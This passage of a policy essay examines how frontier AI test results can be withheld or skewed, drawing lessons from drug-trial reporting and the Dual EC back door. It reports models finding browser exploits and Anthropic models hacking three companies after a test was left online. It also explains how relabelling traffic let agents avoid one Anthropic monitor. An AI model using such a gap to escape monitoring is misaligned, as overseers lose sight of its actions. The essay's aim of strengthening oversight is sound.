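OpenAI's Astra card shows how this can work. Researchers at OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, and it found several previously unknown flaws. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the researchers later determined that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. OpenAI published all this and said it had promptly reported the flaws to the maintainers. It withheld the browser's name, the detailed configuration and the mechanics of the attack because some systems might still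 be vulnerable.

The same approach would work for most government tests. The entries below describe an imaginary test.

| Could normally be public | Should stay private |
|---|---|
| An institute tested the model in August for help with biological weapons | The questions, the answers and the names of pathogens |
| It had nine working days and a reduced-safeguard model | How the developer removed the safeguards |
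| The developer reviewed the report and asked for two cuts, and the institute accepted one | The passage that the institute cut |
| The institute raised one serious concern, and a second test confirmed the repair | The method that got past the safeguard |

None of the facts on the left would help an attacker much. They would show readers whether the testers had enough time, whether the developer had power over the text, and whether anybody acted on the result. Readers need this information most to judge the lab's independence, but polished research papers often omit it.

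A lab may not always be able to publish right away. A developer may not want to reveal that a model exists before launch, so the lab might have to wait until release, or use a code name if the model is never released. Announcing a serious weakness before it is fixed could attract attackers, so the lab might wait until the weakness is fixed or a set deadline passes. In nuclear work, the lab might need the agency's permission even to disclose that a test took place and that the result is classified, and some agencies would refuse.

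Kalkar and colleagues propose handling private material by giving the full report to the company and an outside oversight body, while the public gets a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. If the company refused to provide some evidence, the evaluators would have to disclose the gap. They could also conclude that they lacked enough evidence to judge, so a company could not get a better result by withholding information.

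OpenAI already divides its material in a similar way. It describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of a longer internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. The longer report went to OpenAI's own safety advisers and leaders, who used it to decide that the safeguards were good enough for launch. The company shared some of its threat scenarios with outsiders, which is better than sharing them with no one, but it chose those outsiders itself. Under the Kalkar proposal, the full report on an outside evaluation would instead go to a body that could compare it with the public statement and object if the two did not match.

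## What happened in other fields that relied on publication?

Outsiders cannot count the confidential AI tests that go unreported, but medical researchers have counted unpublished drug trials. Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) results that they need not send to a journal, so researchers can compare the FDA's records with what journals published. In cryptography, by contrast, NIST published a flawed standard in full and outside experts found the flaw, but companies kept using the standard for years.

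### The missing antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. It must specify beforehand how it will analyse the data, and report the results whatever they are. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews as a complete list of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They looked for each trial in medical journals, and contacted the manufacturer if they could not find it.

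The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, which it considered negative or questionable, only three appeared as such, 22 were not published, and 11 appeared in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA considered 51 percent positive.

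The hypothetical lab's reports were accurate, but it misled readers by publishing most of its benign results and few of its serious ones. These 11 articles went further, because each highlighted a favourable result other than the one the company had told the FDA it would judge the drug by. Nine omitted that main result, and the other two gave it less prominence.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much the drugs seemed to help. They took the average difference in scores between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, and divided it by the spread of scores. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the full FDA data, so the journals exaggerated the benefit by about a third. Each drug still beat the placebo when the researchers combined its trials. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed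 to submit articles or editors had rejected them.

A later analysis, *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, found that only nine of the 74 trials were completely unpublished. Another 23 appeared only in articles that pooled several trials, and readers could find the individual result on the original question for only about a fifth of the trials published this way. One trial of the drug duloxetine appeared in 44 pooled articles. The number of papers about a trial is therefore a poor guide to whether readers can find its results.

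### What compulsory registration changed

Medicine now has a public list of the kind that would have exposed the invented lab's missing reports. The US government opened a register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but registration was slow at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would require trials to be registered in advance, and the rate of registration rose by 73 percent over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of basic results.

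Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| Positive trials that journals reported as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable, according to the FDA | 36 | 15 |
| Of these, reported accurately | 3 | 7 |
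| Reported misleadingly | 11 | 2 |
| Not published | 22 | 6 |
| Apparent benefit in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Benefit in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Accurate reporting of unsuccessful trials rose from about one in ten to nearly half. (The figure for the older drugs is 4 of 37 in the follow-up and 3 of 36 in the original paper.) The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell by half, and it disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. They found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

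The follow-up lists 30 trials. All 22 with a registry number reached a journal in some form, but six of the eight without one did not. This suggests that registration mattered but doesn't prove that it caused the difference, because the unregistered trials may have been older, and a company that planned to publish had more reason to register.

Registration also did not guarantee an honest report. Two registered trials that had each failed appeared only in a pooled article, which highlighted a positive combined result obtained using a different method of handling patients who dropped out.

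Enforcement was also weak. The government had collected none of the more than $5 billion in fines that had accrued under the 2007 law, and many journals still published trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. In the follow-up, Turner and colleagues considered it reasonable to conclude that the new rules had played a major role, but acknowledged that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. Their evidence covers only four drugs, all approved by 2013, so it cannot show whether reporting has improved since.

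### Who could block a paper?

Companies often pay university researchers to run their trials, under agreements that give the company some control over publication. In 2006 Gøtzsche and colleagues studied 88 trial protocols (the plans that researchers submit for ethical approval) from two Danish ethics committees. They found the company could have prevented publication in half the trials.

A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), extended that work to Switzerland, Germany and Canada. It examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 86 percent of those 456, the company had the right to reject or at least review a manuscript. The wording was often too ambiguous for the researchers to tell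 which, so this figure does not show how many companies could block a paper.

Readers of the published articles seldom learned about these rights. The researchers could read the agreements for 268 of the trials that reached a journal, and 197 of the articles did not mention them. Twenty-five articles suggested that their authors had been free to publish as they liked, but the protocols for 18 of those trials showed that they had not. METR's notes about OpenAI's right to approve its reports are unusually frank by comparison.

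Patients may not learn about the restrictions either. A later study of 42 trials, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, found explicit limits on publication in 29 of the 32 that companies had fully sponsored. None of the consent documents for those trials mentioned the limits.

A right to block a paper is not evidence that anyone used it. Researchers have looked for the effects of sponsorship more directly by comparing the results of company-funded trials with those of other trials. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises a review of 48 such studies by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review found that industry-sponsored trials were more likely to report that a product worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial.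 Cochrane's 2017 review covered 75 studies of more than 8,000 trials and reached much the same results as earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

A company could produce this pattern without falsifying data, for example by running trials only on its most promising drugs or by comparing them with a weak alternative. An AI developer could similarly get reassuring results by choosing which questions an evaluator may ask.

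Publishing a trial's research plan, or protocol, may not make its results less likely to favour the sponsor. In a sample of heavily cited trials, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 90 percent of trials with a public protocol and 84 percent of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so these percentages are likely higher than in drug research generally.

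### A random number generator with a hidden key

Computers need unpredictable numbers to create the secret keys that protect messages and websites. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a small amount of real randomness into a long stream of numbers. It keeps a hidden number, called its state, and calculates the stream from it. Anyone who learns the state can predict the numbers that follow and the secret keys made from them.

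In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG or "Dual EC", came from the NSA. It uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. At each step it multiplies Q by its hidden state to get the output, and P by the same state to get the next state. The output should not reveal the state, because nobody has published a practical way to reverse this kind of multiplication.

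But whoever chooses the constants can make P a known multiple of Q. To illustrate with ordinary numbers, suppose that Q is 5, P is 15 and the hidden state is 4. The output is 4 × 5 = 20, and the next state is 4 × 15 = 60. Someone who knows that P is three times Q can multiply the output by 3 to get the next state, 60.

With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the 3 by dividing 15 by 5. On an elliptic curve that division is impractical, so only the person who chose the constants would know the multiplier. That person could predict the output of any generator that used those constants, even though the output would look random to everyone else.

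The real generator discards a small part of each output, so an attacker has to try tens of thousands of possibilities for the missing part, which is easy for a computer. If the generator discarded much more, the attack would become impractical.

### Public warnings and continued use

Experts objected to Dual EC before NIST adopted it. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) recounts that the Norwegian researcher Kristian Gjøsteen told NIST in March 2006 that the generator's output was biased, like the rolls of a loaded die. In May, two researchers in Eindhoven published a stronger version of his attack and concluded that there was no reason to use the generator. NIST left the bias in, although the obvious fix, discarding more of each output, would also have closed the back door.

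In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, announced at a cryptography conference that whoever had chosen P and Q might be able to predict the generator's output. The security writer Bruce Schneier then advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST declined to withdraw it and wrote to him, "We have no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'".

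Dual EC remained in dozens of commercial software libraries after the warning, though many cryptographers thought the warning had ended its use. It was the default generator in BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

Three months before that report, the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* had described an NSA programme to weaken encryption, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to the *Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness found in 2007. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. It withdrew its support in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

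It is hard to know how much damage Dual EC did. FCW reported that the generator was not widely used, because experts had long been suspicious of it. The research site Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* adds that some products were much easier to exploit than others. The public warnings therefore probably protected people who followed the research and could choose their own software, but they did little for customers who bought BSAFE and kept the default settings.

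The 2007 warning was also enough to show that NIST should not recommend the generator, because NIST's experts only needed to know that someone could have kept the key, not whether the NSA had. But it took a leak of classified documents six years later to make NIST act.

### What NIST had known, and what it changed

After the leak, NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to review how the agency wrote cryptographic standards. Seven outside experts gave individual assessments to the committee, which published them in July 2014. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), shows that NIST had learned of the possible back door in 2005, a year before it published the standard.

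NIST responded at the time by adding a method for generating new constants. But it still recommended the NSA's constants, and products had to include them to pass its certification tests for the generator. NIST told the reviewers that it had made no further changes because the Defense Department was already using the generator and a back door seemed unlikely.

Edward Felten of Princeton, one of the seven experts, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. He found no sign that NIST's staff had known of one. He believed they had acted in good faith but deferred to the NSA instead of exercising independent judgement.

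NIST's staff depended on the NSA partly because they lacked the NSA's expertise. In a draft of a related standard that Bernstein and colleagues quote, the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could check his section on Dual EC, because he had reached the limit of his competence. In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q had come from. Johnson replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of generating it and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly. Kelsey said years later that he had not understood why this mattered.

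The reviewers did not recommend cutting ties with the NSA. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and Felten noted that the NSA had strengthened some earlier standards. The committee recommended that NIST hire more experts, work more openly with outside cryptographers, and be able to reject the NSA's advice. Vint Cerf of Google, another of the experts, wrote that NIST must not be subject to an NSA veto. A 1989 agreement had nearly given the NSA one, since either agency could send a disagreement to cabinet secretaries and NIST could not act until the secretaries resolved it. A revised agreement in 2010 dropped that provision, but a joint group still had to review NIST's security techniques before public disclosure.

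The review had its own problems with secrecy. The NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the outside experts could read it, and sent nobody to their main meeting. The committee still believed that NIST had reconstructed events in good faith and as thoroughly as the records and time allowed.

Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, described the changes that followed:

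- NIST would list NSA co-authors as authors. The 2006 standard had named only NIST staff as authors.
- It would identify any other contribution from the NSA.
- Algorithms that the NSA developed would need public review and analysis before NIST considered them for a standard.
- NIST would publish the comments it received on drafts and answer each one publicly.
- It would keep better records, because staff had struggled to reconstruct what had happened.

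Kelsey thought these changes might help, "but mostly they're not enough". He put more hope in independent expertise and a different culture at NIST. He also pointed out that nobody seemed to have used the standard's method for generating safe constants. The method offered a way to avoid the back door, but NIST had left it to individual companies to use it.

### How far do the comparisons carry over?

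Medicine has better measurements than AI does, but AI testing lacks the conditions that made them possible. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, so companies have to give it their results. CAISI and UK AISI have no such power over AI models. Drug trials are also easier to count because each has a defined group of patients and a main outcome fixed in advance, whereas two AI evaluators might disagree about whether a week of testing was one test or five.

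The researchers also needed access to the regulator's files. They got the reviews of the eight oldest drugs from colleagues who had obtained them through the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy requested records on the AI testing framework under the same act and received none.

The percentages from the antidepressant studies therefore cannot serve as estimates for AI labs, and even the direction of the bias might differ. Drug companies almost always want a positive result, but an AI developer may welcome a high score on a hacking test and dislike evidence that its model sabotages research. An agency may want to keep both results secret, and a lab that favours stricter regulation may prefer to publish alarming results. The medical evidence still shows that selective reporting can seriously distort a large scientific literature, even in a field where researchers value publication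 and journals have expert reviewers.

The institutions in the cryptography case are much closer to those in AI. NIST is CAISI's parent body, and the NSA now leads the classified benchmarking of AI models. As with Dual EC, a civilian body has to work with an intelligence agency that knows more about parts of the subject and has interests of its own.

But Dual EC was a published standard, so outside researchers could find the weakness without asking for access. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark or a private test report would be harder to discover, and critics would have less evidence if officials ignored them.

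The back door in Dual EC could expose the communications of people whose software used the algorithm, while a distorted AI test would mainly harm people who relied on its result. The NSA's intelligence work also gave it an obvious reason to weaken encryption. It has less to gain from a false score for an AI model, so Dual EC is better evidence that NIST can defer too much to the NSA than that the NSA would falsify an AI test.

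NIST's reforms would only partly help CAISI. NIST designed them for cryptographic standards, but CAISI could easily adopt the rules on naming NSA contributors and keeping records. Public review, the strongest protection, would not work for the NSA's classified benchmark because reviewers would have to see the questions.

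## Which safeguards could do what publishing cannot?

The public cannot review a classified benchmark or a confidential test report, so either someone has to review such material on the public's behalf, or the testers need terms that make unwelcome findings hard to suppress. Researchers and legislators proposed many such safeguards in 2026, but only a few are in use. Most protect testers from developers, and very few from the state.

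### Withheld results

A developer has the strongest reason to object to publication once it has seen the results. The obvious remedy is to agree on publication before the test starts, when neither side knows what the tester will find. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see it first and could correct errors and redact sensitive material, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish its plans for acting on the recommendations, with reasons for any it rejected.

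A weaker safeguard is an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part. Readers could guess that a blocked report was unfavourable, but not how unfavourable.

A proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei would let a developer redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but would not let it redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. However, unfavourable findings are often commercially sensitive, since news that a safeguard fails half the time could drive customers away. An agreement could close this gap by limiting the commercial category to things a competitor could copy, such as training methods.

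METR already uses two other protections. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses the redactions in the public version. Readers who can't see a deleted passage at least have the opinion of someone who has seen it. When METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated AI research, it published its original review beside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This is useful because readers can normally compare only finished reports. Publishing both versions would fail as a safeguard if a developer got its changes in before the evaluator finished the "original".

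A report should also state every restriction on its contents. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian institute would still withhold hazardous details about weapons, hacking datasets and jailbreaks. METR comes close to stating every restriction, but even its Frontier Risk Report omits some supporting context without marking each omission, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

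None of this would reveal a test that nobody reports. That would require testers to enter each test in a public register before it began, as drug companies now do with trials. Nobody seems to have set up such a register for AI. Kalkar and colleagues propose part of one. Before testing, an evaluator would record a plan naming the question, model version, methods and evidence needed, and would have to justify any later change. If an oversight body published a one-line entry for each plan, using a code name for an unreleased model, readers could see which plans never led to a report.

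A developer could evade the register by calling an awkward test an informal consultation. Agencies would probably demand an exemption for classified tests, though they could still publish the number of tests each year.

### Who could read the classified results?

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, which contractors run for the government, as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside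 work, so they do not rely on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. An evaluator that officials turned down could then check whether it should have qualified. There is no sign that the government has adopted either proposal.

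The research centres would be independent of developers but not of the state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), they depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors them. That relationship is supposed to help them give objective advice, because they know the agency well, but it also gives them a reason not to upset it. The NSA sponsors one of the centres the Federation suggests, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre with a different sponsor would be a better judge of the NSA's benchmark.

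Inspectors general, who are agencies' internal watchdogs, are another option. They can read classified records and report to Congress, and the NSA and the Commerce Department both have one. An inspector general could establish how many unfavourable findings an agency had withheld and whether officials had classified them properly, then publish those conclusions without revealing the findings. But a president can remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once, including the Defense Department's.

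Members of the congressional intelligence committees can also see classified findings if they know what to ask for, but they usually cannot tell the public what they learn. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament oversees GCHQ, but it was not designed to oversee the ordinary department that UK AISI belongs to. None of these bodies appears to have published a review of pre-deployment testing.

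### Control over the questions

An evaluator needs the freedom to follow unexpected leads. During three weeks inside Anthropic, METR discovered that one monitoring system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic, which would then avoid the monitor entirely. METR also found a flaw that had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. An evaluator working from outside with a fixed list of questions would probably have missed both flaws.

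Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own risk-assessment staff. The developer would grant further requests by default and would have to give a specific reason for any refusal. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitration authority, which does not exist yet, would make a final, binding decision.

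Kalkar and colleagues' option of reporting insufficient evidence would also spare an evaluator from choosing between reassurance and accusation when it can't support either. But it would put pressure on a developer only if the result had consequences. A developer with something to hide would readily accept "insufficient evidence" if customers and regulators treated it as a technicality.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much an auditor has taken on trust.

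| Level | What the audit involves | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | yes; they recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at risks across the company | a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | fewer assumptions still, and a fuller range of systems and risks | not yet |
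| 4 | enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | not yet |

Even the second level would not rule out deception, so a clean audit today cannot show that a developer has hidden nothing. The levels could also mislead if developers advertised the number without the limitations. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold, for example because the developer has changed the model.

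Researchers disagree about whether working inside a developer makes an evaluator more or less independent. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedded evaluators will adopt the developers' focus on catastrophic risk and neglect more common harms to workers and customers. As an example of this focus, they cite a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. The bill would have the government act only on an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

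They are right about the agenda, but only an insider could have found the monitoring flaws at Anthropic. Evaluators can study many everyday harms from outside, so embedded work need not replace that research unless it takes all the money and staff.

These proposals mostly concern developers' control over which questions evaluators study. An evaluator under contract to an agency could protect itself by reserving the right to study any subject using public models and unclassified information.

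### Loss of access

Other industries deal with this threat by law. Nuclear plants and large banks cannot remove their inspectors after a bad report. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and a banking regulator has staff permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have a similar continuous presence at AI developers. If reviews happen only at a developer's request, the developer may request them mainly when it expects a good result. Amodei has promised an outside team ongoing access to Anthropic, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised evaluators employee-like access. The promised access would be better than a six-day visit, but either company could withdraw its promise.

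A permanent team may also become too friendly with the developer that hosts it. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, imposing a waiting period before they can join the developer or a competitor, and having the team's colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. The first two would be difficult in a field with so few qualified people.

Evaluators could protect one another by insisting on the same terms, so that a developer could not easily replace a demanding evaluator with a more obliging one. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes a network of evaluation organisations, which announced a standard for independent evaluations at its launch. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues cite the Forum for these minimum conditions:

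- The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- It discloses and manages its conflicts of interest.
- It has no significant commercial ties to the developer.
- Its payment does not depend on what it finds.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have met the first condition, because OpenAI had the right to approve the report. The standard also can't prevent a developer from hiring someone outside the Forum. In September, for example, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a large consulting firm.

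### Financial dependence

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency would not give a top rating, the bank could try another. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same will happen in AI if developers keep choosing their own evaluators. They propose a compulsory fund instead.

1. Developers pay a fee that depends on the size and complexity of the work.
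2. A separate administrator invites qualified evaluators to bid, and chooses among them mainly on competence.
3. The developer may object that an evaluator has a conflict or lacks a qualification, but may not pick a different one.
4. The administrator pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of work. A favourable result earns no bonus, and neither does finding more faults.
5. A reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator can veto.

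Evaluators also couldn't sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, since they might go easy on a potential client. The fund has precedents. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and public companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money voluntarily, starting with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. This would be quicker to set up than a compulsory fund, but the companies could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, has the same weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

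Neither AI fund exists. METR already refuses payment from developers, but this leaves it dependent on donors, and donations probably could not pay for regular audits of every large developer.

A compulsory fund could also make evaluators more dependent on the state, because a public body would approve its budget and fees. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the organisation overseeing evaluators could be non-governmental, to protect it from political changes. Brundage and colleagues favour a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with the government giving final approval to its standards. Either would give evaluators some independence from officials, although a government that approves the standards could still influence what evaluators look for.

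### Retaliation by the state

The available protections are weakest against lawsuits. The usual legal proposal is a safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to sue an evaluator for good-faith testing within agreed limits. That promise does not bind anyone else who might be harmed. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test connected to the internet. A promise from Anthropic would not stop those companies from suing the partner. Anthropic has since developed security practices for outside evaluators, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

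A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. But an agency could still punish an evaluator by cancelling a contract or withdrawing a security clearance.

Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve evaluators' right to report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. They propose that evaluators take unresolved concerns first to a senior safety official at the developer, then to its board and, in exceptional cases, to the government. This process makes sense if the developer is hiding something, but it is much less useful if the government is the one withholding information.

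Intelligence employees and contractors can take certain serious concerns to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. The law does not protect them if they give classified information to a journalist. California protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but that law was not written for outside evaluators.

Courts and legislators can check government action after it happens. After the June export order against Anthropic, members of Congress from both parties demanded to know its legal basis, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Commerce Department said when it lifted the controls that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". A dispute like this might put an evaluator with a few dozen staff out of business, even if Anthropic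 could afford it.

Better protection would require published grounds for any penalty, written reasons, a quick appeal, and keeping the officials who test models separate from those who can ban them. In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. Such a regulator could provide that separation, but industry would have a say in its work, which might make it less independent of developers.

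### Three legal routes

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create a civilian system in the United States. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Democratic and Republican cosponsors. Verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months. The developers would also have to publish information about their models and report safety incidents.

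The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this approach. This would discourage lenient audits, but it would also give the Commerce Department power over the evaluators, months after the same department banned Anthropic's models. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

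The bill had not received a hearing by mid-September. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December.

Illinois has passed SB 315, but the annual audits it requires do not start until 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. Since the developer hires the auditor, the auditor's independence will depend on how strictly Illinois interprets "financially independent." The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, including a published framework that describes how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

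California took a different approach in September. Under its SB 813, evaluators can apply to the state for official recognition, but developers don't have to use them.

The European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most capable models. There are exceptions, including for developers that search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) was still seeking advice on what "independent" and "qualified" should mean. The code's confidentiality rules favour developers. They submit full reports to the Commission's AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only as far as managing the risks requires. They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries.

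Federal officials do not administer the Illinois and European rules, which is an advantage for an evaluator worried about the US government. The FRONTIER Act could remove part of that advantage. According to the office of its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, it would federalise the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York. Developers would then have one set of rules, but evaluators would lose a source of authority that a hostile administration could not control.

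### The White House accord

The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump on September 29 is a single page long, as Crowell & Moring notes. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- internal controls on its models
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
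- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify how to test. The auditors report to the board committee, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's name or report.

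On December 3, officials met the companies and announced deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee will "aim" to have met to review compliance. Of these steps, only the announcement of the process is certain to be public.

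A good auditor could still help, because board members would find it harder to claim they hadn't known about a problem. But a company could hire a lenient auditor, keep a critical report private and replace the auditor the next year, all without breaking the accord. The signatories accepted that making these steps law may make sense later. A law could fix the main weaknesses by requiring a public summary and taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

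### Which safeguards are in force?

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "In use" means that at least one organisation follows the practice voluntarily.

| Threat | Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld results | Publication terms fixed before testing | In use in some of METR's work; proposed as a general rule |
| | Restrictions disclosed in the report | In use at METR, though not for every omission |
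| | Public register of tests | Proposed only |
| | Inspectors general and legislators who can read classified results | In force, but with no known review of model tests |
| | Federally funded research centres as assessors | Proposed only |
| Control over questions | "Insufficient evidence" as a formal result | Proposed only |
| | Binding arbitration over access to evidence | Proposed only |
| | Assurance levels | Proposed only, though level 1 describes existing practice |
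| Loss of access | Continuous embedded access | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| | Legal duty to use outside evaluators | Illinois: passed, with audits from 2028; FRONTIER Act: proposed only |
| | EU code's commitment to external evaluation | In force for signatories, with exceptions |
| | White House accord's external auditor | Agreed voluntarily, and due by December 31 |
| Financial dependence | Evaluator refuses developers' payments | In use at METR |
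| | Compulsory fund that assigns evaluators | Proposed only |
| Retaliation by the state | Court challenges | In force, but slow and expensive |
| | Whistleblower protection | In force for some employees and intelligence contractors; proposed for outside evaluators |
| | Immunity from lawsuits for licensed evaluators | Proposed only |
| | Separate bodies to test models and to ban them | Not in force; the administration has reportedly considered an independent regulator |
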